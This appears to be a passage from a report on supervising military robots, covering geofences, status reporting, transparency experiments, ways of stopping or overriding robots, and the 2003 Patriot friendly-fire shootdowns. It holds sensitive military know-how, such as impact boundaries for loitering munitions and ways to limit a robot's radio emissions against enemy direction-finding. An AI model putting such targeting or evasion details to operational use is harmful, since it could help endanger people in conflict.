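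Yu and Scheidegger tested geofences for cars in a simulator. Their software predicts the car's path and leaves the driver's commands unchanged if the car will stay inside the boundary. Otherwise, it searches for the smallest change in steering and braking that will keep the car inside, and if it finds none, it brakes as hard as possible. They scored each version on a scale where 1 means that it predicted and prevented every breach and never intervened needlessly. On a simulated Audi, the best version scored 0.935, and a version that used a simple textbook model of the car scored 0.850. The best version still intervened in 6.6 percent of the cases where the car would have stayed inside anyway. In half the runs, the car came within about half a metre of the boundary, which would be too little margin for a position error of 3 metres.

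*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports a simulation in which drones slow down as they near the boundary and stop exactly on it. The hardware trials covered only boundary detection and radio jamming. The overshoots on the VISTA suggest that a real drone would not stop so precisely.

### How a limit gives the robot more freedom

A robot can move anywhere inside its boundary without asking its operator for permission. The supply robot whose route ran 100 metres from an ambulance track needed a visit from its operator every minute. At the robot's speed of 1.7 metres a second, the margin is about 5 metres with good navigation and 52 metres with jamming. Both are less than 100 metres, so a boundary along the track would leave the robot's route open, and the operator could return to visiting it every four minutes.

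How much freedom the commander gains depends on the size of the area. Suppose she wants a scout robot to find out whether enemy vehicles are using a valley road. She could confine it to a 200-metre square on the near ridge, or give it a square kilometre that takes in two ridges and the wood between them. At 5 metres a second, the two orders compare as follows:

| | 200-metre square | 1-kilometre square |
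|---|---|---|
| Ground the robot can use with a 13-metre margin | 76 percent | 95 percent |
| Ground it can use with a 60-metre margin | 16 percent | 77 percent |
| Time to drive from corner to corner | 57 seconds | 4 minutes 43 seconds |
| If smoke hides the road from the near ridge | It has to ask for a new area | It drives to the other ridge |
| Ground where friendly mortars might hit it | 4 hectares | 100 hectares |

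With the small square, everyone else knows where the robot is, even when it cannot report. The mortar section can fire almost anywhere, and a patrol knows which ridge to avoid. But the robot will probably need help sooner, and if its navigation is jammed, it can use only a patch 80 metres across.

The large square suits a robot that is likely to lose contact or meet surprises. The commander can recover some of the predictability by combining limits. For example, she might let the robot use the whole square kilometre except the patrol's path through the wood, and require it to be back on the near ridge by 21:00, when the mortars are due to fire.

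However, combined limits can trap a robot. Suppose it has battery power for 3 kilometres, the direct way back is 2 kilometres through ground that closes at 21:00, and the way round is 4 kilometres. A monitor that checks only the nearest boundary will let the robot carry on until 21:00, when the direct way closes and the robot lacks the power to go round. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this problem by checking whether each high-level command would still leave the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. According to the paper, most run-time assurance for vehicles checks only for immediate dangers such as collisions.

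### When the boundary is wrong for the situation

People may walk into a permitted area that was empty when the commander drew it. Ruitenberg (2026), in *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*, reports that NATO plans a zone along its eastern border where only uncrewed systems operate, so that machines take the first losses. Brigadier General Chris Gent, an officer at NATO's land command, described it as a zone "where you're not going to put humans in harm's way". NATO can plan to keep its own soldiers out, but it cannot guarantee that no farmer, deserter or wounded soldier from either side will be there.

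The longer a mission lasts, the more likely it is that someone will enter the area. If people enter at random about once every ten hours, the chance that someone comes in is about 5 percent during a half-hour mission and about 39 percent over five hours. A commander who has just checked the ground can rely on that check for a short mission but not for a long one. She can set an expiry time after which the robot must withdraw or get fresh permission. She can also send it a new boundary when a patrol reports people, if the radio works. A boundary limits only where the robot goes, so if the robot may meet people without warning, she also needs a rule for what it does near them.

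A boundary can also keep a robot from reaching cover when it comes under fire. Suppose shells begin to land in the scout's field, and the robot could shelter in a ditch 40 metres beyond the edge. At 5 metres a second it could reach the ditch from the edge in 8 seconds, but asking permission might take two minutes. Yu and Scheidegger distinguish hard fences, which a vehicle must never cross, from soft ones, which allow a graded response. If the edge marks a minefield, the fence should be hard, even if that means losing the robot. If the edge only separates two platoons, the commander might let the robot go up to 50 metres past it under fire, as long as the robot notifies both platoons.

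A soft edge gives the enemy some influence over the robot, since a few shells can drive it across. The commander should therefore soften an edge only where she could accept having the robot on the other side at any time. Yu and Scheidegger's design uses emergency braking as its fallback, which is safe for a car on a test track. But a robot that stops in the open under shellfire is an easy target, and it may be carrying a casualty.

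The map can also be wrong. If all of it is 30 metres out of place, the commander can widen the margin from 13 metres to 43, but no margin helps with a minefield that is missing from the map. The vehicle in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* had no sensor except its navigation unit and relied on a model of the terrain and obstacles that the researchers had made beforehand. It carried a safety driver who could take over. A supply robot without a safety driver would drive into any trench dug since the survey, unless it had sensors that could detect it.

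An incomplete map is less dangerous when it marks permitted areas than when it marks forbidden ones. If engineers forget to mark a minefield as forbidden, the robot could drive into it. If the robot may use only ground that engineers have checked and listed, leaving out a safe field just means a longer route. That delay can also be fatal when the robot is carrying a casualty, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

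### Why a limit on place is not enough

A robot that stays inside its permitted area can still harm people there. If it carries a machine gun, its bullets can also travel more than a kilometre beyond the boundary.

Armies use separate lines to control movement and fire. An earlier edition of *FM 3-90 Tactics* lists no-fire areas and restrictive fire lines alongside its limits on movement. The US Army's *Not Just Arbitrary Lines* describes a division that separated its close and deep areas with a coordinated fire line, beyond which artillery can fire without further clearance. Several months later, the division used a brigade boundary instead. A robot that stored the old lines would have been working from an outdated plan, and an armed robot would also have needed to distinguish the lines that governed movement from those that governed fire.

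A loitering munition needs one boundary for its flight and another for its point of impact. A commander might order the munition to search a square 5 kilometres on a side and attack any enemy radar it finds. If the boundary applies only to flight, it could circle just inside the edge and dive on a radar 500 metres outside. If fragments are dangerous out to 100 metres and the munition may misjudge the target's position by 50 metres, the impact boundary has to lie 150 metres inside the edge of the ground where harm is acceptable. This leaves 88 percent of the 5-kilometre square for impacts, but only 49 percent of a 1-kilometre square.

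Reducing the search area lowers the number of things the munition could attack by mistake. If objects that its sensor might confuse with an enemy radar are spread evenly, with one in every 5 square kilometres, the large square contains five of them on average and the small one 0.2. If the area is small enough and the commander has a recent photograph of it, the commander knows nearly as much about what the munition will hit as someone who fires a missile at a chosen target. A time limit matters too, because a mobile radar may leave and something else may arrive. The US directive on autonomous weapons refers to both the time and the area of an engagement.

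The boundary still does not protect civilian radars inside it. If an airport's radar stands in the middle of the square and matches the munition's target description, the munition will destroy it even if the geofence works perfectly. The commander has to exclude the airport by name, tighten the target description, or require a person to approve the attack. The munition also cannot stop and wait when its time runs out, as a ground robot can, so she has to specify in the order whether it then flies home or disarms and comes down on ground she has chosen.

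## Status reports from the robot

The commander knows from a movement limit where a robot will not go, but the robot could be almost anywhere inside a permitted square kilometre. She needs status reports to find out where it is and how the mission is going.

### What a robot can report

| Report | Example from the supply robot | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| "Still working" signal | "Robot 3, driving itself" | Fixed interval, often every second |
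| Position | "600 metres along the east track at 20:36" | Fixed interval |
| Fuel and faults | "Battery at 40 percent, left rear wheel overheating" | Fixed interval for the battery, at once for a fault |
| Current activity | "Waiting for a vehicle to pass" | When the activity changes |
| Next steps | "Turning left at the culvert in two minutes" | When the plan changes |
| Confidence | "80 percent sure that the track ahead is clear" | With the statement it qualifies |
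| Request for a decision | "Track blocked. Permission to use the field on the left?" | When the robot reaches the limit of its authority |

Engineers call the "still working" signal a heartbeat. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of a widely used message standard for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, describes a typical arrangement. Each machine sends a heartbeat over a radio link about once a second, and the others treat that machine as disconnected after several heartbeats fail to arrive. The signal carries little more than the machine's identity, type and current mode.

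Reports sent at fixed intervals arrive whether or not anything has happened, so the operator can suspect a problem if one is missing. Reports sent only when an event occurs save radio time, but when none arrives, the operator cannot tell whether all is well or the robot is unable to transmit. Most missions therefore need both kinds of report.

### How often the robot should report

A scout robot that drives at 5 metres a second and reports its position once a minute may be 300 metres from its last reported position just before the next report. Reporting every 30 seconds reduces that distance to 150 metres but doubles the transmissions from 60 an hour to 120.

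| Interval | Greatest distance from last known place | Area it could be in on open ground | Area it could be in on a 40-metre-wide corridor | Reports an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 m | 0.8 hectares | 0.2 hectares | 360 |
| 30 seconds | 150 m | 7 hectares | 0.6 hectares | 120 |
| 1 minute | 300 m | 28 hectares | 1.2 hectares | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 m | 707 hectares | 6 hectares | 12 |

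The corridor figures assume that the robot keeps driving forward. On that assumption, a robot that reports every five minutes from a corridor is easier to find than one that reports every 30 seconds from open ground, so a movement limit can save many transmissions. In practice the distances are longer. A two-second network delay adds 10 metres, the robot's position error adds more, and one lost report doubles the distance.

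The right interval between reports depends on how people will use the information. If mortar shells must not land within 200 metres of the robot, a mortar section that gets a report every minute has to keep its fire at least 500 metres from the robot's last reported position. With a report every ten seconds, 250 metres is enough, and the area closed to the mortars shrinks from 79 hectares to 20.

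Frequent reports take up the operator's attention. Five robots that each report once a minute send 300 messages an hour. If the operator spends three seconds on each, reading them takes 15 minutes of every hour, or 30 minutes if the robots report every 30 seconds. Software can filter out most of the messages, but somebody has to decide which ones it should show the operator.

Reports also use bandwidth, and pictures need much more of it than positions do. If a position report takes 400 bits and live video takes 2 million bits a second, one second of video uses as much capacity as 5,000 position reports. A crowded or partly jammed network may carry position reports from twenty robots but not live video from one.

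The most dangerous drawback of status reports is that an enemy can use the robot's radio emissions to locate it. A receiver with a directional antenna can find the direction of a signal, and two receivers in different places can locate its source where the two directions cross. A receiver that is 5 kilometres away and accurate to 2 degrees will be wrong by up to about 175 metres to either side, which is close enough to tell a drone crew where to search. From several such fixes, the enemy can work out the robot's route and guess where the platoon is.

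A robot that sends a tenth-of-a-second burst every minute transmits for six seconds an hour, while one that streams video transmits continuously. The robot is also harder to detect if it transmits at lower power, uses a directional antenna, or reports only from behind a hill that shields the signal from the enemy. It can also switch off its transmitter and leave its receiver on so that the operator can still send it orders, though the operator's own transmissions may then reveal his position.

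The robot can also save transmissions by comparing its position with its plan. The operator's software assumes that the robot is on schedule, and the robot reports only if it is more than, say, 50 metres from where the plan puts it. If a fallen tree stops a robot that should be moving at 5 metres a second, the gap reaches 50 metres after ten seconds and the robot reports. On an uneventful half-hour trip it sends nothing, and the operator still knows its position to within 50 metres. A destroyed robot also sends nothing, so the commander should add a regular report, perhaps every five minutes.

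### What the robot is doing, why, and what it expects

If a robot has stopped, its position does not explain why. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, divide the information an operator may need into three levels:

- Level 1: what the machine is doing, its goals and the actions it proposes
- Level 2: its reasons, including the constraints it took into account
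- Level 3: what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is

At the washed-out culvert, the robot reports at level 1 that it plans to turn into the field on the left. At level 2, it adds that the culvert is impassable and the other track is in view of the enemy. At level 3, it adds that the detour will take six minutes and has a 90 percent chance of success.

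The model draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it and predict what will happen next. Each of these steps builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat the levels in their model as separate kinds of information, so an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected result.

The aim is for operators to accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". Chen and colleagues stress that better information need not increase trust. An operator who understands an unreliable robot better should trust it less.

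### What the experiments found

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model on people directing a mixed group of simulated uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software assistant recommended one plan and offered a second-best alternative. Each participant did eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three out of eight missions, outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong.

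People made better choices when they had more information, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. Barnes and colleagues add that misuse and disuse both fell once the assistant gave its reasons, and that trust rose when it also gave predictions. In a follow-up, the researchers tested uncertainty separately and found that showing it improved choices, most clearly by helping people reject wrong advice, but did not significantly increase trust. In experiments with a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad, reasons and predictions helped, but adding information about uncertainty did not help further.

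More information can also do harm, as it did in the RoboLeader studies. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the early studies for Australia's defence science agency and found no clear answer on how much or what type of information a machine should give its operator.

Later Australian experiments found a more troubling pattern. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The software's recommendation was right 75 percent of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored the vehicles and the outcomes it predicted.

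Among students who saw no confidence ratings, the fuller display raised the share of right advice they accepted from 85 to 91 percent, but the share of wrong advice they rejected hardly changed, from 72 to 73 percent. They therefore chose correctly in 86 to 87 of every 100 missions, up from about 82, but still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations. Across the whole experiment, the fuller display also made decisions faster, lowered workload slightly and increased trust. The extra trust is a doubtful benefit because the students became hardly any better at catching errors.

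In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) pooled six experiments with this kind of task and found the same pattern. With the fuller display, people accepted more of the right advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice.

The result may differ from Mercado's because the software made a different kind of mistake. Mercado's assistant went wrong because it lacked information that the participants had, so its explanation could show them what it had left out. In the Australian task, the software missed or miscalculated something already on the screen, and the students had to check its work to notice. A commander is more often like Mercado's participants, because she may know about a patrol or a minefield missing from the robot's map.

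#### Should the robot state its confidence?

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 60 and 90 percent. The students did pay attention to the labels. They rejected 74 percent of the software's wrong advice when it was somewhat confident, compared with 64 percent when it was highly confident. But they also rejected more of its correct advice when it was somewhat confident. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the labels brought no overall benefit.

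This result makes sense because advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still better than a coin toss. The lower label was a reason to check more carefully, but not to choose the other vehicle. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this result with an older study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time. The labels helped those pilots because they could often do better by rejecting such advice. A confidence rating therefore helps most when a low rating should change the operator's decision.

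#### Should operators choose how much they see?

Tatasciore and colleagues ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, who could choose the fuller display whenever they wanted it. The students chose it in only 41 percent of missions, and 33 of the 161 students never chose it. They asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than having either display all the time. A commander who wants somebody to check the reasons behind a dangerous decision should therefore have the robot send those reasons without being asked.

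When a robot asks permission to take a detour, experimental results favour sending a recommended route as well as the evidence, rather than sending only the evidence so that operators have to think for themselves. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested software with and without recommendations on 142 students. Across the whole experiment, students chose the right vehicle 89 percent of the time with recommendations and 85 percent without. Those who saw the software's calculations were slightly better at judging whether these were accurate when it made no recommendation, at 94 percent against 93.

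#### What operators should learn beforehand

Operators can learn some of this before the mission, which saves radio time. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, with advice from software that was right about 87 percent of the time. When the researchers explained beforehand which factors the software used, students followed its advice more and steered more safely than in an earlier experiment. But unlike the earlier version, this software also took the rules of the road into account, so the explanation may not be the only reason for the improvement. In a second experiment, showing the software's confidence next to its advice did not help.

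A written explanation may add little to what people see. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had people watch a simulated machine-learning program do a reaction test and told some of them about a bias in its performance. The warning did not change their trust ratings or their brain responses. The researchers concluded that people build trust mainly by watching a system perform. The participants never had to act on the program's answers, but the result is a reason to let operators see a robot fail in training.

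These experiments mostly used students who had one task and plenty of information on the screen to check the advice against. In the Australian vehicle experiments, they also learned after every mission whether they had been right. An operator managing five robots under fire has none of these advantages and may have only the robot's own report to go on.

### Weak points and their remedies

A robot can report only what its sensors and software detect. If a crate of ammunition falls off and the robot has no load sensor, it will report a complete delivery. If its wheels spin in mud, the wheel counter will show progress while the robot stands still.

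Commanders can catch errors in a robot's reports by checking them against a second source that is unlikely to fail in the same way. If a load sensor misses one lost crate in 20, and the soldier who unloads the robot independently misses one in 20, both will miss only one in 400. A second camera on the same robot helps much less, because the same dust can blind both cameras. In simulations that Barnes and colleagues describe, operators benefited from having video from both a ground robot and a drone.

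Even a heartbeat can mislead, because a simple program may keep sending it after the driving software has frozen. MAVSDK, a software library for MAVLink vehicles, addresses this with its *Heartbeat Watchdog*. The main program has to keep confirming that it is running, and if it misses the deadline, the heartbeat stops until the program confirms again. Engineers still have to make sure that the confirmation comes from the driving software, since another part of the program could keep running after the driving software freezes.

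A robot can also report high confidence and be wrong, so a unit should compare the robot's past confidence figures with how often it was right. If the robot was 90 percent confident 50 times but right only 35 times, the operator should treat a reported 90 percent as 70 percent. For important decisions, the robot should also send a picture and a list of the information it used. In the casualty evacuation, if engineers with a chainsaw had been near the fallen tree, such a list could have shown the commander that the robot had not taken them into account.

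Operators stop reading routine messages when nearly all of them report that nothing has changed. The usual remedy is the exception report, which is sent only when something crosses a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. Suppose five robots each alert the operator whenever they stop for ten seconds. If each sends six alerts an hour and only one of the 30 matters, the operator will soon dismiss them all. Chen and colleagues note that false alarms are the most likely reason people stop trusting automation. Raising the threshold to two minutes might cut the total to six alerts an hour, but the operator will hear of a real breakdown nearly two minutes later.

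With exception reports, the operator treats silence as good news, yet a robot may also be silent because it is hiding, an enemy is jamming it, a hill is in the way or a shell has destroyed it. Suppose it reports every minute, one report in five fails to get through, and the enemy has a 1 percent chance of destroying it in any minute. The chance that it is destroyed after one missed report is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.048, or about 5 percent

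The chance that something has happened to the robot is about 23 percent after two missed reports in a row and about 61 percent after three, if reports fail at random. In a valley that blocks every signal, three missed reports are almost no evidence that anything has happened to it. The operator's radio may help detect jamming, because a jammer strong enough to drown out the reports also shows up as noise on the receiver.

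The better remedy is to agree beforehand on what silence means. The commander can list where and when she expects the robot to be silent, and set a deadline for its next report. If the deadline passes without a report, the operator knows that something is wrong, though he doesn't yet know what it is.

### Records for later review

A robot can store far more data than it transmits. If it makes ten entries a second of 100 bytes each, an hour's log takes up only 3.6 megabytes. A robot moving at 5 metres a second travels half a metre between entries. The log should include the robot's orders, its map, its software version and every message it tried to send. The operator's station should record which reports arrived and when somebody opened them. With both records, an investigator can find out whether the robot failed to report, the radio failed to deliver the message, or nobody read it.

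The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by Barnes and colleagues, requires an interface that provides "traceable feedback on system status". Unarmed robots need records as well. After the casualty evacuation, the commander could check a log to see whether the robot had tried to send a notification before it began the detour. Units also need logs to check confidence figures and adjust alert thresholds. But the enemy may destroy the log along with the robot, or capture it and learn the route. The robot should therefore encrypt the log and send a short copy of the most important entries when radio conditions allow.

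### What a reporting order should contain

Suppose the supply robot leaves at 20:30 for the platoon two kilometres away, on a trip that takes 20 minutes. The commander might give this order:

| Part of the order | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Regular reports | Send position, battery level and activity at 20:35 and 20:40. |
| Exceptions | Report at once any fault, any stop longer than two minutes, any person on the track, or too little battery to return. |
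| Requests for a decision | If the track is blocked, send a picture, one recommended route, the reasons for it and the time it adds. |
| Planned silence | Send only exceptions and requests between 20:40 and arrival. |
| Unplanned silence | If a regular report is two minutes late, the operator calls the robot. If the platoon has not confirmed delivery by 20:55, he tells the commander. |
| Independent check | The platoon sergeant counts the crates and confirms delivery by field telephone. |
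| Reader | The operator answers exceptions and requests, and software checks the regular reports. |
| Record | Store position every second, all messages, and the camera images from a minute before and after each exception. |

The robot transmits twice on an uneventful trip, compared with 1,200 times if it sent a heartbeat every second. But the commander does not know exactly where it is during the last ten minutes. That is acceptable when it is carrying ammunition and nobody else needs the track. If an ambulance might use the track, or if the robot were carrying a casualty, she would need reports at least once a minute and would have to accept a greater risk that the enemy finds the robot.

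## Taking back control and shutting down

Suppose a status report shows that the supply robot has turned onto a track that an ambulance is about to use. To prevent a collision, the operator has to pick a suitable command, and it has to take effect before the two vehicles meet.

### Six ways to step in

"Stop the robot" can mean several different orders.

| Intervention | Order | What the robot does |
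|---|---|---|
| Pause | "Wait there." | Keeps its task and continues when the operator releases it |
| Change of task | "Go to the aid post instead." | Drives itself to the new destination |
| Takeover | The operator steers it by remote control | Follows his steering until he hands control back |
| Aborted attack | "Break off." | Holds fire, or diverts a munition already in flight, but may keep moving |
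| Emergency stop | "Stop now." | Brakes and cuts power to its motors until somebody has checked it |
| Permanent disabling | "Destroy your electronics." | Becomes useless to its owner and to an enemy who captures it |

An operator can change the robot's task with one short message, and the robot keeps avoiding obstacles by itself. To take over the driving, the operator needs live video, a continuous link and recent driving practice. An emergency stop would be a poor choice on the ambulance track, because the robot would block the way until somebody came to check it. Sending it into the field beside the track would keep the way clear.

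### What counts as a safe state

An emergency stop should leave the robot in a safe state, one it can stay in for a while without causing or suffering serious harm. For a ground vehicle, this usually means standing still with the brakes on. However, the vehicle should not stop immediately if it is on a track that others need, in the open under shellfire, or carrying a casualty who needs a surgeon. In those cases, it should first drive to a spot the commander has chosen and then stop.

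A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its safe state is to circle at a set height and then land at a chosen site before its fuel runs out. If an operator cuts the engine at 100 metres and the aircraft glides 10 metres forward for each metre it descends, it could come down anywhere within a kilometre. A four-rotor drone can hover or land, but it falls if somebody cuts its motors.

With its engine off, a boat in a current of one metre a second drifts 600 metres in ten minutes, possibly into a shipping lane or onto rocks. Other boats can also hit it if they do not know that it has stopped or cannot steer round it. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat struck its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, Reuters reported. The Maritime Executive's *New Video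 Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the second boat approached at high speed and appeared to continue on its course afterwards. Neither account says whether anyone tried to stop the second boat.

An armed robot under fire needs separate commands for its gun and its wheels. If one button stops both, an operator who wants to prevent a mistaken shot also leaves the robot exposed. With two buttons, the operator can lock the gun while the robot drives to cover. Locking the gun can still endanger people if the robot is protecting a platoon's flank, so the commander may first need another weapon to protect that flank.

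### How much time the operator needs

Before a command can take effect, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do, and the radio has to transmit the decision. If these steps take 10, 8, 2 and 1 seconds, the total is 21 seconds. A robot moving at 5 metres a second travels 105 metres in that time, and another 5 metres while braking. The operator can therefore stop it about 40 metres short of an ambulance track that is 150 metres ahead, but if the track is only 80 metres ahead, the robot will reach it before the command takes effect.

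| Change | Time until the command arrives | Distance before braking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 seconds | 105 m |
| The radio takes half as long | 20.5 seconds | 102.5 m |
| An alarm cuts noticing to 2 seconds | 13 seconds | 65 m |
| The alarm also names the problem, which cuts understanding to 3 seconds | 8 seconds | 40 m |
| The robot drives at 2 m/s, with no alarm | 21 seconds | 42 m |

A faster radio hardly helps, because the person accounts for 20 of the 21 seconds. A good alarm or a slower robot helps much more.

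The time to intervene ends when nobody can undo the act, which may happen well before any harm occurs. An operator can stop a gun only before it fires. A missile that accepts an abort command in flight gives the operator longer, but this helps only if he learns in time that the target is wrong.

### People who suddenly have to step in

Most measurements of sudden takeovers come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

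Traffic and distraction both affect how long drivers take to regain control. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. In another, young drivers who were reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. If these drivers' times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for such data, about 41 percent took longer than the average and about 4 percent took more than twice as long. A system that allows only the average time will therefore give many users too little time.

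Liang and colleagues recommend giving each driver as much warning as the system predicts that driver will need to take over, plus a buffer. A longer warning improves the takeover up to a point, but drivers may mistake a very early one for a false alarm. If a robot's operator normally needs 11 seconds after an alarm to understand, decide and transmit, and the commander adds a buffer of 9 seconds, the alarm has to sound 20 seconds before the robot reaches the danger. At 5 metres a second, that is 100 metres away.

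A robot's operator will usually be slower than these drivers. The drivers were sitting in the car and could see the road, and their time was measured only up to their first movement, right or wrong. An operator who has been helping one robot out of a ditch has to work out where a second robot is and what it is doing before taking over.

He also needs to know the robot well enough to judge whether it needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by showing the robot where to go. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot would cover.

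Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced participants, often as soon as the robot stopped moving. Their help did not significantly increase the area the robot covered compared with working by itself, and some of their interventions made it do worse. The robot covered more when intermediate or experienced participants stepped in. In one of the four tunnels, it did better alone than with human help. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, close to the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the intermediate group's 4.2. The experienced group had only five members, so its results are uncertain. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, and novices felt this most strongly.

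Skilled operators improved the results in real missions. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran 16 outdoor search missions, lasting ten hours in total, for *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. Robot teams with an operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety-related events than robots alone. For 70 percent of the time, the robots largely ran themselves while the operator influenced them, for example by sending them towards promising areas or through places where they tended to make mistakes. But in routine conditions, robots alone found about as many objects and covered about as much ground as teams with an operator.

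### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of why the crews did not prevent the shootdowns. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the accidents.

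The Patriot missile system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Its designers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and it is more likely to misidentify what it detects. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews needed it in the Gulf War of the early 1990s because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and the Army came out of that war trusting the system too much.

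In the first accident of 2003, Patriot classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew fired in self-defence, which the rules allowed against such missiles.

Commanders then wanted to check again before any further shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which paused firing until somebody made a launcher ready. The pause failed after radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the units below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As its missile neared the supposed target, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18.

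Releasing a pause should not be enough to trigger a dangerous action. A safer design would show the operator what the robot is about to do and require a separate order before it acts. Unarmed robots need the same protection. If one operator pauses a supply robot beside an ambulance track and a colleague releases the pause to test the motor, the robot may drive onto the track.

A Patriot crew can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, finding that he had enough evidence to act. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an F-18, since the system had identified the target as a ballistic missile. Based on the times used earlier, an operator needs 18 seconds just to notice and understand a mistake, so he cannot abort in time if the missile hits after 15 seconds.

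Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. It had trusted the system naively, shortened training, and taught crews to perform drills by rote instead of questioning the system's output. The general in charge of the air defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that a supervised system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He gave a similar warning in an unpublished paper in 1992. Witnesses raised a similar concern in Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

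After the accidents, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews to check its identifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

The accidents also made Patriot much less useful to the Army. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. In *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley expected the same to happen with armed robots, with an accident surprising the leadership, which would then impose rules so strict that the robots would be of little use.

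### When overriding helps

Hawley also warns against supervising a system too closely, because operators who do not trust it can be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes two experiments for the US Army that tested when it helps to override a robot.

The first study used small robotic vehicles in a 1/35 scale model of an Iraqi city. The task had three parts: detecting a possibly important object and stopping the robot, identifying the object, and choosing a response under the rules of engagement. In the manual version, the operator did everything. In the automated version, software did everything, but the operator could override its identification and its choice of response. In the shared version, the operator identified objects and the software did the rest.

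| Version | Accuracy in detecting objects and stopping |
|---|---|
| Manual | 37 percent |
| Automated | 67 percent |
| Shared | 58 percent |

These figures show that software was much better than a busy person at spotting objects and stopping in time. They do not measure the effect of overriding, because operators could override only the later steps. On those steps, the shared version did best except when the operator had a heavy workload. Barnes and colleagues conclude that choosing the response was best left to the software and that overriding it can be counterproductive.

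The second experiment, a computer simulation with pedestrians crossing the robot's path, compared two ways for the operator to intervene. With management by consent, the robot always stopped and waited for the operator to approve or change its proposed response. With management by exception, it went ahead unless the operator overrode it. The software was right either 60 or 90 percent of the time.

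Management by exception gave the best results overall. Operators corrected many of the unreliable software's mistakes and did little damage when the software was reliable. When the robot needed their consent, they more often replaced correct choices with wrong ones. Even so, they trusted the robot more when it needed their consent than when it was fully autonomous.

Suppose an operator corrects 60 percent of the software's wrong decisions but also overturns 10 percent of its right ones. The same operator could improve one robot's decisions and make another's worse, depending on how often each robot's software is wrong.

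| Software alone | Wrong decisions he corrects, per 100 | Right decisions he spoils, per 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent right | 24 | 6 | 78 percent right |
| 90 percent right | 6 | 9 | 87 percent right |

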